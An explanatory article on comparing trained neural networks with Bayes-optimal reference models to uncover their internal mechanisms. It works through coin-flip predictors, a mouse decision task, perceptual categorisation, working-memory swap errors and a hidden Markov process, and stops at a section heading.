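# Using Normative Reference Models to Find the Mechanisms Inside Trained Neural Networks

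## What a normative reference model is and how a gap is measured

A normative reference model, or *reference*, is an explicit model of the best way to do a task, given stated assumptions about the data, the goal and any limits on the solver. It specifies what the answers should be, and often what an ideal solver would need to remember along the way. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience use references to study artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large arrays of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Anyone with access can read the trained weights, but reading them does not reveal the steps by which the network reaches its answers. A *gap* is any measured difference between the network and the reference, in outputs or in internal representations. The *mechanism* is the series of steps by which the network's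 weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) turn inputs into outputs. Researchers can treat a mechanism as established only after they have intervened on those steps and seen the outputs change as expected.

A researcher states the task precisely, including how the data arise and what counts as a good answer, and derives the best solution, which serves as the reference. She runs the network and the reference on the same inputs and records where they disagree, by how much and in which direction. The disagreements suggest a hypothesis about what the network computes instead. Different computations can produce the same errors, so the hypothesis remains a guess until she changes something inside the network and checks whether the result matches the hypothesis's prediction.

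Published studies do not always follow this order. Sometimes researchers find a mechanism by other means and use the reference model afterwards to explain its errors. It is therefore worth checking in each case whether the gap led researchers to the mechanism.

### Origins in the study of vision and reasoning

The approach is older than modern neural networks. In 1976 Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, argued that the central nervous system needs description at four nearly independent levels: the nature of a computation, the algorithms that implement it, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. The version that became standard has three levels, which Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, list as computational, algorithmic and implementation. A pocket calculator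 and a child with a pencil can both add correctly, so they agree at the computational level, but they differ at the other two. The main difficulty of the method is getting from a reference, which describes the computational level, to a mechanism, which belongs to the lower levels. Marr and Poggio held that the problem determines the nature of the computation, but that the choice of algorithm also depends on the available machinery. Knowing the best answer therefore narrows the possible algorithms but doesn't show which one is in use.

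Vision scientists turned the computational level into something they could measure. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* quotes the psychologist Wilson Geisler, who defined the ideal observer as a hypothetical device that "performs optimally in a perceptual task given the available information". An experimenter computes how well such a device would do at a task such as detecting a faint light, then compares people's performance with that result. People usually do much worse. Yuille and Kersten give two reasons: the ideal observer is given the exact process that generated the stimuli, and human vision is adapted to natural scenes rather than laboratory displays. Similarly, a gap can arise between a neural network and its reference because the reference uses information that the network lacks, or because the network was trained on data unlike the test data.

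The comparison also works on parts of a system. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* distinguishes analysis of the whole organism from analysis of a single processing stage. It cites early work that calculated the chance of detecting a light from the number of photons absorbed in the eye, then related the result to retinal cell responses. If information is already missing at one stage, it was lost at that stage or earlier.

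Around 1990 the psychologist John Anderson extended this style of explanation to memory, categorisation and problem solving, calling it *rational analysis*. His procedure was to specify the goal of the cognitive system and the structure of its environment, assume as few computational limits as possible, derive the optimal behaviour, compare it with what people do, and revise, usually by adding limits. *The Bayesian boom* describes the same process in ideal observer work, where researchers add human capacity limits to the ideal observer until its performance approaches that of humans. The paper treats this process as a tool for uncovering mechanism.

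*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez et al., 2020) sorts models by the question they answer. A descriptive model states what happens, a mechanistic model explains how, and a normative model explains why, by reference to a goal and constraints. The paper argues that normative models are often most useful when the system falls short of them, because the shortfall can reveal an unsuspected goal or constraint. In its example, foraging rats and mice stayed at reward sites longer than a reward-maximising animal would, and accepted offers with delays too long to be worthwhile. Adding a hidden cost to the model made this behaviour optimal, and later behavioural and neural work found that the cost worked much like regret at leaving an option. The later work matters because a researcher who can add any cost can make almost any behaviour optimal.

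### Why a network trained to predict should approach Bayes

For many of the networks that researchers study in this way, the choice of reference follows from how the network was trained. In a coin-flipping task, for example, a computer draws a new coin for every training sequence, with its probability θ of landing on 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network is not given θ. It receives the flips one at a time and, before each flip, outputs a probability that it will be 1. Training penalises it by the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in *nats*. A forecast of 0.9 for an outcome that then occurs gives a loss of about 0.11 nats, and a forecast of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30 nats.

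Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show what minimises this loss on average. The loss depends on the flips and not directly on θ, so averaging over many sequences averages over coins too. What remains is the overall probability of each sequence x:

P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ), summed over all θ (an integral, if θ is continuous).

The expected loss of a predictor π is then −Σ P(x) log π(x), which is smallest when π equals P. Conditioning P on the flips so far gives the forecast for the next one:

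P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past).

The forecast for the next flip is an average of the forecasts for every possible coin, weighted by how probable each coin is given the flips already seen. This is the *posterior predictive distribution*, the Bayes-optimal forecast of the next observation. The network doesn't need to be given Bayes' rule, because the training sequences already have the right statistics. A network that fits them well enough will give these forecasts with its weights fixed and only its internal state changing as flips arrive. When a language model adapts to new data in its input this way, researchers call it *in-context learning*.

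For the coin, the sum has a simple answer. After n flips with k ones, the probability of each θ is proportional to θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the average of θ under that distribution is (k+1)/(n+2). This formula gives 1/2 before any flips and moves towards the observed frequency as flips accumulate. An ideal solver only has to remember n and k, because the order of the flips doesn't affect the forecast.

Ortega and colleagues' result requires that the network be able to represent the optimal predictor. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) name two conditions in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. Some setting of the weights must produce the optimal forecasts (*realizability*), and training must find that setting (*convergence*). The argument therefore predicts that training will produce the optimal predictor if both conditions hold, but experiments are needed to check whether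 it does so for a given network.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues ran that experiment in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using fourteen small tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, the network forecast coin flips, three-way draws or continuous quantities. The other four were *two-armed bandits*, games in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal solutions, and separate training runs that had differed early on converged to the same behaviour. The tasks had twenty steps and summaries of two to four numbers, and Mikulik and colleagues say that either condition may fail on harder tasks.

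### From excess loss to a measured gap

The same reasoning says how to measure a gap in forecasts. Let p be the reference's distribution for the next observation and q the network's. When outcomes really follow p, the network's expected log loss is −Σ p(a) ln q(a), summed over the possible outcomes a. The reference does not have zero loss either, because the next flip is uncertain even for an ideal forecaster. Its expected loss is −Σ p(a) ln p(a). Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves

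D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)],

the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of q from p. It is zero when the two forecasts agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to something that can happen.

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step forecasts, so its logarithm is a sum. Adding up the divergences over the steps and averaging over histories therefore gives the expected excess loss on the sequence. Genewein and colleagues state that, over whole sequences, any predictor's expected excess log loss relative to the Bayesian mixture equals the KL divergence between the two. A researcher who knows the reference's loss can subtract it from the loss on an ordinary loss curve to get the average gap.

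Mikulik and colleagues did nearly this for the forecasting tasks, summing the divergences over each episode and averaging over many episodes. For the bandits they compared the rewards earned, because a useful measure ignores differences that don't affect the goal. Two players can pull different levers and both play optimally, so comparing action probabilities would have shown a gap where none existed.

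Excess loss can arise at two places inside a network. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out a decomposition, which he credits to Silva and colleagues, for a network that compresses the past into an internal summary S and computes its forecast from S alone. Let pₛ be the best forecast that anyone could make from S. Then

expected D(p‖q) = expected D(p‖pₛ) + expected D(pₛ‖q).

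The term D(p‖pₛ) is the loss from information missing from the summary, and D(pₛ‖q) is the loss from reading the summary badly. In Chedid's worked example, two equally likely histories call for the forecasts (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but the network maps both to the same S. Its best possible forecast is then (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.368 nats. If its read-out gives (0.6, 0.4) instead, that adds about 0.020 nats. Retraining the read-out can remove the 0.020 but not the 0.368, because the read-out receives the same S for both histories. The same distinction appears in vision research, where *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* credits ideal observer analysis with separating the effects of the visual representation from inefficiency in the decision.

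### A coin example: the same gap from two causes

Suppose a network trained on the coin task has just received the flips 1, 1, 0, 0. With two ones in four flips, the reference forecasts 3/6, or 0.5. It makes the same forecast after 0, 0, 1, 1 because the counts are the same.

If the network keeps a running average in which each flip weighs half as much as the next, the weights from newest to oldest are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 15/8. After 1, 1, 0, 0, the ones have a total weight of 3/8, so the forecast is (3/8)/(15/8) = 0.2. After 0, 0, 1, 1, their total weight is 12/8, so the forecast is 0.8. In each case the gap is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22 nats.

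Another network might count perfectly but start from a wrong assumption about the coins, behaving as though it had seen nine extra zeros before the sequence began. Its forecast would be (k+1)/(n+11), or 3/15 = 0.2 after either sequence. The gap would again be 0.22 nats both times.

| Predictor | Forecast after 1, 1, 0, 0 | Forecast after 0, 0, 1, 1 | Gap each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, (k+1)/(n+2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
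| Average favouring recent flips | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 nats |
| Exact counter with a wrong prior | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 nats |

On these two sequences, the direction of the gap distinguishes the networks, but its size does not. The averager errs towards whatever came last, which suggests that its memory fades. The counter always errs towards zero, which suggests a mistaken starting assumption. A researcher who averaged the forecasts over the two sequences before comparing them with the reference model's would get 0.5 for the averager and wrongly conclude that it had no gap.

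Longer sequences separate the two further. After forty flips with twenty ones, the counter's forecast has risen to 21/51, about 0.41, and its gap has shrunk to 0.016 nats, because the real flips now far outnumber the nine imaginary flips. The averager does not improve. If the last two flips were ones, it forecasts more than 0.75 no matter what the other thirty-eight were, a gap of at least 0.14 nats. It therefore helps to vary the inputs in the ways that distinguish the candidate explanations (here order and length) and to look at the pattern of the errors before their average.

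The averager also shows why Chedid's decomposition needs care. In exact arithmetic, its whole gap is read-out error, even though it seems to lose old flips. The weighted sum preserves every flip. After 1, 1, 0, 0 it is 3/8, which in binary is 0.011, and those digits are the four flips from newest to oldest. A better read-out could count them and recover the right forecast. But every real network stores the sum with limited precision, so the oldest digits disappear and no read-out can recover them.

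### What can cause a gap

A gap can have several causes, and only some of them lead to an interesting mechanism. One cause is the network's architecture, which training cannot change. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor with no memory of earlier observations cannot in general match the Bayesian mixture, however flexible it is otherwise. Mikulik and colleagues measured this effect in networks that received only a window of recent observations. Performance was much worse with short windows. Extending the window to the full episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others it levelled off below that of networks with a proper memory. An unconstrained ideal is a poor guide in such cases, so researchers sometimes derive a *constrained reference*, which is optimal among the solutions that the architecture or a resource budget allows.

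Training may also have stopped too early. In Mikulik and colleagues' runs, the networks mastered different parts of the episode at different times, so a network stopped halfway has a structured gap that further training would remove. There may also have been too little data. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, note that a trained network equals the posterior predictive distribution only in an idealised limit of sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation. The test sequences may also be longer than those in training. Ortega and colleagues point out that accuracy then depends on how well the network generalises, which the optimality argument does not cover.

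Finally, the reference may be wrong. Suppose the coin's bias changes now and then without notice. Recent flips then deserve more weight than old ones, and the formula (k+1)/(n+2) is no longer optimal. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences like this. The exact Bayesian solution averages over all the places where the bias might have changed, and a recurrent network matched its performance over 10,000 test sequences of 256 flips. Compared with simple counting, the same network would seem to have a bad memory. Genewein and colleagues also scored an oracle that receives the times when the bias changes. A network that receives only the flips can't be expected to match this oracle, so the gap between them mostly reflects the information the network lacks.

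Experiments can distinguish these causes. If unfinished training caused the gap, more training will close it and a larger memory won't. If the architecture caused it, the reverse is true. If neither helps, and the errors are systematic and the same across training runs, researchers should recheck the reference model's assumptions before theorising about the network.

### Looking inside the network

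Most of the networks in this line of research are of two types. One is the *recurrent network*, which reads its input one item at a time and, at each step, computes an output and a new fixed-size internal state from the current input and the previous state. The *LSTM*, which both Ortega and colleagues and Mikulik and colleagues used, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps. The reference model makes a direct prediction about the state, because a recurrent network can store information about past inputs only there. When Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM on coin flips and plotted its states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the optimal predictor's grid of head and tail counts.

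A *transformer*, the type of network behind today's large language models, keeps a vector for every position in the input instead of compressing the past into a single state. Every layer reads from and adds to these vectors, which are called the *residual stream*. Information moves between positions by *attention*. Each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can attend to, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key. A transformer could count ones by attending equally to all earlier flips, or favour recent flips by giving them higher scores.

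A *probe* is a simple model that a researcher trains to read some quantity, such as the number of ones so far, from a network's activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a flexible enough probe could extract the exact count from the averager's weighted sum, although the averager's forecasts never depend on the count as such. Mikulik and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small network to translate the LSTM's states into those of the optimal predictor. On many tasks, the translated states matched the predictor's about as well before the LSTM was trained as after. They suspect that a large random network maps almost every input history to a different state, so nearly anything about the history can be recovered from that state.

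Translating in the opposite direction, from the optimal predictor's states to the LSTM's, sometimes gave poor outputs even after training. The proposed explanation is that the optimal predictor represents heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as one state, while the LSTM may represent them as two because training doesn't reward it for discarding the order. The outputs of these networks were close to optimal, so a network can have an output gap near zero even when its internal states differ from the reference's. Different beliefs about the hidden quantity can also yield identical forecasts.

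Unlike probes, interventions test causes. *Ablation* removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and measures what gets worse. *Patching* replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. Both methods can mislead. Removing a component can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the damage may then reflect that unfamiliar state more than the component's normal function. This is one reason to prefer the average value to zero.

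One patch is enough to tell the two imaginary coin networks apart. A researcher feeds the network 1, 1, 0, 0, replaces its internal state with the state it reaches after 0, 0, 1, 1, and records its forecast. If the network is the averager, the forecast jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, but if it is the counter with the wrong prior, the forecast stays at 0.2 because the two states hold the same counts.

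## Networks trained on animal decision tasks

Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks on the tasks they give to animals. They can record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons, but they can read every unit of a network and every weight between units. Some of these tasks also have a known optimal solution, so researchers can compare the network with that solution as well as with the animal.

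### The mouse task and its Bayesian reference

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of twenty-two neuroscience laboratories, trains mice on a decision task. On each trial, a stimulus of low or medium contrast appears on the left or the right, and the mouse earns a small reward for indicating the correct side. Trials come in blocks. Within each block, the stimulus appears on one side 80% of the time, and the favoured side switches between blocks without any signal. In *Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice* (2020), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a simulated version of this task and studied how the networks solved it.

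A good player has to infer two hidden variables. The *stimulus side* can change on every trial, and the evidence for it arrives within about a second. The *block side* stays the same for at least 20 trials, then has a 2% chance of switching on each trial. Blocks last at most 100 trials and average about 60. Knowing the block side helps most when the stimulus is hard to see. With no visible stimulus, a player who picks the block side is still right 80% of the time.

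Each simulated trial lasts several time steps. At every step the network receives one noisy number for each side, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is the stimulus contrast (between 0 and 2.5) on the correct side and 0 on the other. A third input carries feedback of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.05 for each step of waiting. The network has 50 units and outputs a probability for each side. It responds when either probability passes 0.9, so its own dynamics determine how much evidence it collects.

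The reference splits the problem in two. Within a trial, it combines the observations o with a prior for the stimulus side s:

P(s | o, past) ∝ P(o | s) P(s | past).

The likelihood P(o | s) multiplies the probabilities of the observations at each step and averages over the possible contrasts. The prior comes from the block side b. After the response, the feedback reveals where the stimulus really was, and the reference updates its block belief once:

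P(bₙ | s₁…sₙ) ∝ P(sₙ | bₙ) Σ P(bₙ | bₙ₋₁) P(bₙ₋₁ | s₁…sₙ₋₁), summed over the two values of bₙ₋₁.

With a switch probability of 0.02, a reference that starts by giving left and right blocks equal probability assigns a right-hand block a probability of 0.8 after one stimulus on the right and about 0.94 after two. After the second, it assigns a probability of about 0.75 to the next stimulus also being on the right. This reference is slightly less than ideal because it uses the same switch probability on every trial, although no block can end in its first 20 trials.

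Schaeffer and colleagues used two versions of the reference. The *Bayesian actor* decides when to respond, using the same 0.9 threshold. The *Bayesian observer* receives exactly the observations the network received before responding. A difference between the network and the observer therefore reflects worse inference from the same evidence, while a difference between the observer and the actor reflects the network's timing.

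### Small gaps in behaviour

The network answered 85.5% of trials correctly. Its accuracy was close to that of both baselines across the range of contrasts. It earned rewards at nearly the observer's rate but fell short of the actor's, partly because it responded much sooner than the actor when the stimulus was weak.

The network also gave the block too little weight. When the contrast is zero, the actor follows the block, so it is right 80% of the time if the stimulus is on the favoured side and 20% of the time if it isn't. The network's figures were slightly closer to 50%. Poor tracking of the blocks could produce this error, but Schaeffer and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because the network's accuracy recovered after a switch almost as fast as the reference's. From behaviour alone, the network seemed to infer the block well but use it a little too weakly.

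### Two beliefs in one plane

The activity of 50 units can vary in 50 directions, but two directions accounted for 88.7% of the variance. Schaeffer and colleagues then looked in that plane for the two hidden variables, the stimulus side and the block side. The output weights define the direction that encodes the stimulus side, and 93.4% of that direction's length lay in the plane. They trained a probe to classify the block side, and it was correct on 82.6% of held-out cases using all 50 units and 82.5% using the plane alone.

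The two directions met at an angle of 73 degrees, so movement towards "stimulus on the right" also moved the state some way towards "block on the right". Each observation moved the state about five times as far along the stimulus direction as along the block direction. The state could cross from one stimulus side to the other within a trial, while it drifted slowly towards the correct block over many trials.

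Averaged over trials, the network's position along the block direction closely followed the observer's block belief, after the researchers rescaled one to fit the other. But the network's block belief fluctuated more from trial to trial than the observer's did, and it moved further in response to trials with strong evidence for one side.

The reference model updates its block belief only after each trial, using the stimulus's true side. A stimulus on the right multiplies the odds of a right-hand block by four, whether it was clear or faint. The network instead updates its beliefs about the stimulus side and the block at every time step from the same noisy observations, so a clear stimulus shifts its block belief more than a faint one. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a coupling between the two inferences.

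Plots of how the state moves under different inputs showed how one circuit does both jobs. A strong stimulus moves the state towards one of two stable points, where both beliefs favour the right or both favour the left. Between trials the state settles onto a *line attractor*, a line of positions at which it can rest. The line runs mostly along the block direction, so the resting position stores a graded block belief. It also tilts slightly towards the stimulus direction, so the next trial starts with the stimulus belief already leaning towards the favoured side. Feedback had almost no effect on the state, although the reference model uses it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that feedback adds little when most answers are correct, and that combining it with the chosen action is harder to learn.

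### Reducing the network to two units

To extract the circuit, Schaeffer and colleagues introduced *Representation and Dynamics Distillation*, or RADD. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to copy a large network's outputs. RADD trains it to copy the large network's internal states, after projecting them onto a few chosen directions. If zₜ is the projected state at step t, oₜ the input and ẑₜ₋₁ the small network's previous state, training adjusts the weight matrices A and B to minimise

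Σ ‖zₜ − tanh(A ẑₜ₋₁ + B oₜ)‖², summed over time steps.

With the stimulus and block directions as the projection, two units were enough. Each unit's new value is the tanh of a weighted sum, with these weights:

| Input to the sum | Weight for stimulus belief | Weight for block belief |
|---|---|---|
| Previous stimulus belief | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Previous block belief | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Left observation | −0.19 | −0.04 |
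| Right observation | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Feedback | 0.005 | 0.021 |

The weight of 0.31 turns the block belief into a prior for the stimulus, and the weight of 0.19 lets an unfinished judgement about the current stimulus alter the block belief. The two timescales come from the recurrent weights, which have eigenvalues of about 0.98 and 0.40 for small activity. One combination of the beliefs therefore fades over roughly 40 steps and another over about one. A perfect line attractor would need an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

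The two-unit network scored 86.9%, slightly above the original, after the researchers chose the strength of its read-out, so two units can represent the solution. A two-unit network trained directly on the task never learned to recognise blocks, even with four times as many training steps. According to the poster by Schaeffer and colleagues, a two-unit network distilled from the outputs also failed to reproduce the original's behaviour.

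The poster attributes the network's performance below the Bayesian optimum to the coupling, but some of the shortfall probably comes from the read-out, which also controls when the network responds. The small distilled network has the same coupling and does better than the original when its read-out is stronger or weaker. The coupling is also useful, because feedback is weighted so lightly that nearly all the evidence about the block has to arrive through the observations and the stimulus belief. Deleting those connections would leave the block belief with almost no evidence. A fairer test would replace them with a single update at the end of each trial, but the paper reports no such intervention.

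The coupling was found in the network's internal activity, since its responses after a block switch looked close to optimal. The angle between the two directions suggested that the beliefs might interact. A trial-by-trial comparison with the observer's posterior then showed the excess fluctuation, and the dynamics explained it. A researcher with only the network's choices could have measured the early responses and the weak prior without learning that the two inferences shared a circuit.

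The Fiete Lab's later summary, *Long overdue* (2021), describes the network's solutions as "not Bayesian but rather simple linear filters over time". The arithmetic of the reference shows how such a filter can come so close to it. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that the block favours the right. Each stimulus on the right adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to L, and each one on the left subtracts the same amount. L then shrinks towards zero to account for the chance of an unseen switch. While L is small, it shrinks by about 4% per trial, so the exact calculation is nearly a leaky running sum, as with the coin whose bias changes. At L = 2.7 it shrinks by about 10%, and a linear filter with a fixed leak cannot follow the change.

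It is less certain how far the result generalises. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer observed that the whole analysis seemed to rest on one trained network, without statistics, and reported the authors' reply that they had checked four. Even if the networks agreed, mice might use a different circuit. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how training can favour simple solutions so strongly that different networks converge on effectively the same one, which biological circuits may not use.

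Some direct evidence comes from mice. Schaeffer, Bonacchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural population dynamics for hierarchical inference in mice performing the International Brain Lab task*, drew four predictions from a network of this kind: the two variables have overlapping directions, evidence moves both, feedback does not change how evidence accumulates, and the two kinds of dynamics are present. Recordings from three high-performing mice matched all four, and the mice fell short of the Bayesian reference in ways similar to the network. This analysis is preliminary and comes from a conference abstract.

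### Suboptimal rules on the way to the optimum

The mouse study examined a network after training. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, also tracked how far networks were from optimal performance during training. They trained small, general-purpose networks on nine perceptual tasks, giving them only the correct answer after each trial, not a probability. After enough training, the networks were close to optimal on all nine tasks.

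For categorization tasks, Orhan and Ma measured a network's gap from the optimal solution as the KL divergence between the optimal posterior and the network's output, divided by the information that the input carries about the category. A perfect match scores 0%, and a network that ignores the input and answers from the prior scores 100%. They also built a deliberately inferior reference that ignored differences in the inputs' reliability. It did much worse than the optimal solution in most of the tasks, so a network with a small gap in those tasks could not have been ignoring reliability in the same way.

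One task required the subject to sort stimuli into two arbitrary categories under varying sensory noise. The best boundary between categories can depend on the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that both categories centre on zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 12, and that noise of standard deviation σ blurs each observation x. The optimal rule is to choose the narrow category when |x| is below k, where

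k² = v₁v₂ ln(v₂/v₁) / (v₂ − v₁), with v₁ = 9 + σ² and v₂ = 144 + σ².

k is about 5.2 without noise and about 9.1 when σ is 6. An observer who doesn't compute this formula might still approximate it. Orhan and Ma compared the optimal rule (OPT) with three simpler ones, in which the boundary is constant (FIX), a linear function of σ (LIN) or a quadratic function of σ (QUAD).

A network received the same sequence of trials as one monkey, and its weights were updated after each trial. Its input noise was set to match the monkey's estimated sensory noise. As training went on, the rule that best described the monkey's choices changed from QUAD to LIN. Across 50 simulated networks, QUAD was also the rule most likely to fit best early in training, and LIN was the most likely later.

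The network's learning curve also matched the monkey's, but this is weaker evidence than the match in the order of the rules, because Orhan and Ma had chosen the learning rate to fit the monkey's curve and had not fitted the order. The comparison supports their proposal that some suboptimal behaviour in animals reflects too little training. However, it covers only one monkey, and the same approach failed for six human subjects, who consistently outperformed the networks, perhaps because the experimenters had described the task and shown them examples beforehand.

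QUAD and LIN describe where the boundary lies, and Orhan and Ma did not identify hidden units that carry out either rule. Elsewhere in the study, they did use the structure of the optimal solution to find a mechanism. In several tasks, multiplying all the input activity by a constant, or *gain*, leaves the best estimate unchanged but makes it more certain. Orhan and Ma worked out that a hidden layer needed mostly negative input weights and positive biases to keep its average activity steady as the gain rose. A higher gain then silences more units but makes the remaining ones respond more strongly, so activity is sparser when certainty is higher.

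One of these tasks is to convert an object's position relative to the eye into its position relative to the head. A network trained on it had those weights and biases. The sparsity of its hidden activity rose with the input (a correlation of 0.81), while the average hidden activity did not. In tasks where the optimal output does depend on the gain, average activity tracked the gain, as the analysis had predicted. The evidence is correlational, but it shows that a reference can guide the search for a mechanism even when there is almost no gap between the network and the reference.

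### Training networks to make an animal's errors

A network trained to perform well may never make the errors that a researcher wants to explain. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, studied such a case in visual working memory. A subject sees two coloured items in different places. After a delay, a cue indicates one location, and the subject reports the colour that was there. Most answers fall near the right colour, but some, called *swap errors*, fall near the colour of the other item and give the distribution of answers a second peak. Swap errors happen more often when the items are close together.

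The optimal solution is to report the cued colour, and networks trained to minimise squared error gave answers with a single peak around that colour. Radmard and colleagues tried to force swaps from such a network by placing the items closer together than in training and by adding noise to its activity. Neither change produced a second peak. They therefore trained networks to reproduce the whole distribution of answers, including errors, instead of to minimise squared error.

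Real experiments yield too few trials for this, so they generated artificial answers from a statistical model of behaviour. In the two-item version the probability of a swap is

P(swap | d) = e^f(d) / (e^f(d) + e^c),

where d is the distance between the items, c is a fixed score for the correct item, and f sets how strongly the other item competes at that distance. The researchers chose f by hand to produce no swaps, equally frequent swaps at every distance, or more swaps between close items. To train a network on a distribution with two peaks, they borrowed from *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples in small steps. Each time step after the cue became one denoising step, and the final output was the reported colour.

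They compared the networks with Panichello and Buschman's recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques, whose swap rate was roughly 10%. The activity for each item's possible colours formed a ring. Before the cue, the rings for the two items lay in perpendicular planes. During the cue, the planes rotated until they were nearly parallel and stayed that way until the response.

In the version closest to the monkeys' task, where the cue names an item, only networks trained with a realistic share of swaps (5–10%) showed the same sharp and lasting rotation. Networks trained for optimal performance did not fully align the planes. Networks trained by the diffusion method on data without swaps also lacked the rapid rise, so the training method alone cannot explain the match.

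In another version, where the cue was a continuous location, Radmard and colleagues tested for a rotation by fitting both a flat line and an S-shaped curve to the alignment over time. If the planes rotate as they do in the macaques, the curve should fit much better than the line.

| Training goal | Swaps in the training data | Error of flat line | Error of S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal performance | None | 0.0097 | 0.0055 |
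| Match behaviour | None | 0.0521 | 0.0391 |
| Match behaviour | 5% at every distance | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Match behaviour | More when items are close | 0.0656 | 0.0003 |

Only the last network shows a large improvement. Both fits are good for the network with a constant swap rate because its alignment hardly changed. The size of the gap was therefore not enough. The network also had to reproduce how the errors depended on distance.

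A swap could arise in three ways. The subject might attach a colour to the wrong location while storing it (*misbinding*), misread the cue (*misinterpretation*), or store both items and read the cue correctly but retrieve the wrong item (*misselection*). Alleman and colleagues' earlier work on the macaque recordings favoured misselection. When Radmard and colleagues applied the same decoding method to their networks, it also placed the errors after the cue, which counts against misbinding.

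The activity after the cue suggests what misselection might look like. When the researchers held one item's colour fixed and varied the other's, the network's states formed two parallel rings. Position around a ring encoded the varying colour, and which ring the state was on encoded whether the network would report that colour or the fixed one. On swap trials, the state was on the wrong ring, although the colour information was intact. When the researchers removed the random noise from a network trained to make swaps, its behaviour became optimal again. The noise is therefore necessary for that network's errors, but the test doesn't show when in the trial it acts.

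Unlike in the mouse study, the researchers built the gap into the training target. Another option, which has been used with foraging agents, is to infer an agent's own assumptions from its behaviour. Training on the errors let the researchers study their mechanism in a network that could otherwise have avoided them, but it relied on the researchers' choices. They set the relation between swaps and distance by hand, and they adopted a more elaborate model of each neuron after standard networks struggled to produce two peaks. They also already knew about the rotation in the macaque data. A stronger test would be to check their new prediction that swaps are more common on trials in which the two planes are already partly aligned before the cue. Nobody had done this in animals when the paper appeared.

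## Transformers predicting a three-state hidden Markov process

The recurrent network trained on the mouse task could revise its beliefs after every observation because its state carried over from one step to the next. A transformer's attention layer has no such state and works on the whole context at once. Researchers used an artificial data source called Mess3 to study how a transformer gets around this. The optimal belief for Mess3 and an approximation that attention can carry out each take only a short calculation, so the researchers could compare both with the network's activations.

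### The Mess3 process and its optimal observer

Mess3 is a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random among states an observer cannot see and emits a visible symbol, or *token*, at every step. It has three hidden states, and its next state depends only on its current one. The blocks in the mouse task followed nearly the same scheme, with two hidden states.

Mess3 has states 1, 2 and 3 and tokens 0, 1 and 2. At each step it moves to each of the two other states with probability x and stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x. It then emits the token that matches its new state (0 for state 1, 1 for state 2, 2 for state 3) with probability α, and each of the other tokens with probability β = (1 − α)/2. When x is small, the process tends to stay in the same state, and when α is near 1, the token usually matches the state.

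The reference is an observer who knows the process and its parameters but sees only the tokens. The observer keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state, and starts with 1/3 for each. If η is the current belief, written as a row of three numbers, and z is the next token, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᶻ⁾**1**).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ᶻ⁾ is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting z. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

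With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a first 0 raises the probability of state 1 from 1/3 to 0.6. The process may then move before it emits the next token, so the probability of state 1 falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48. If the second token is also 0, the observer multiplies the three probabilities by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescales them, which gives state 1 a probability of 0.288/0.392, or about 0.735. The calculation is recursive because each belief depends on the one before it.

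A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by an amount that depends on where the point was. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten tokens, and plotting the belief after each sequence produces a *fractal*, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This arrangement of reachable beliefs is the *belief-state geometry* of the process.

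### Belief states in the residual stream

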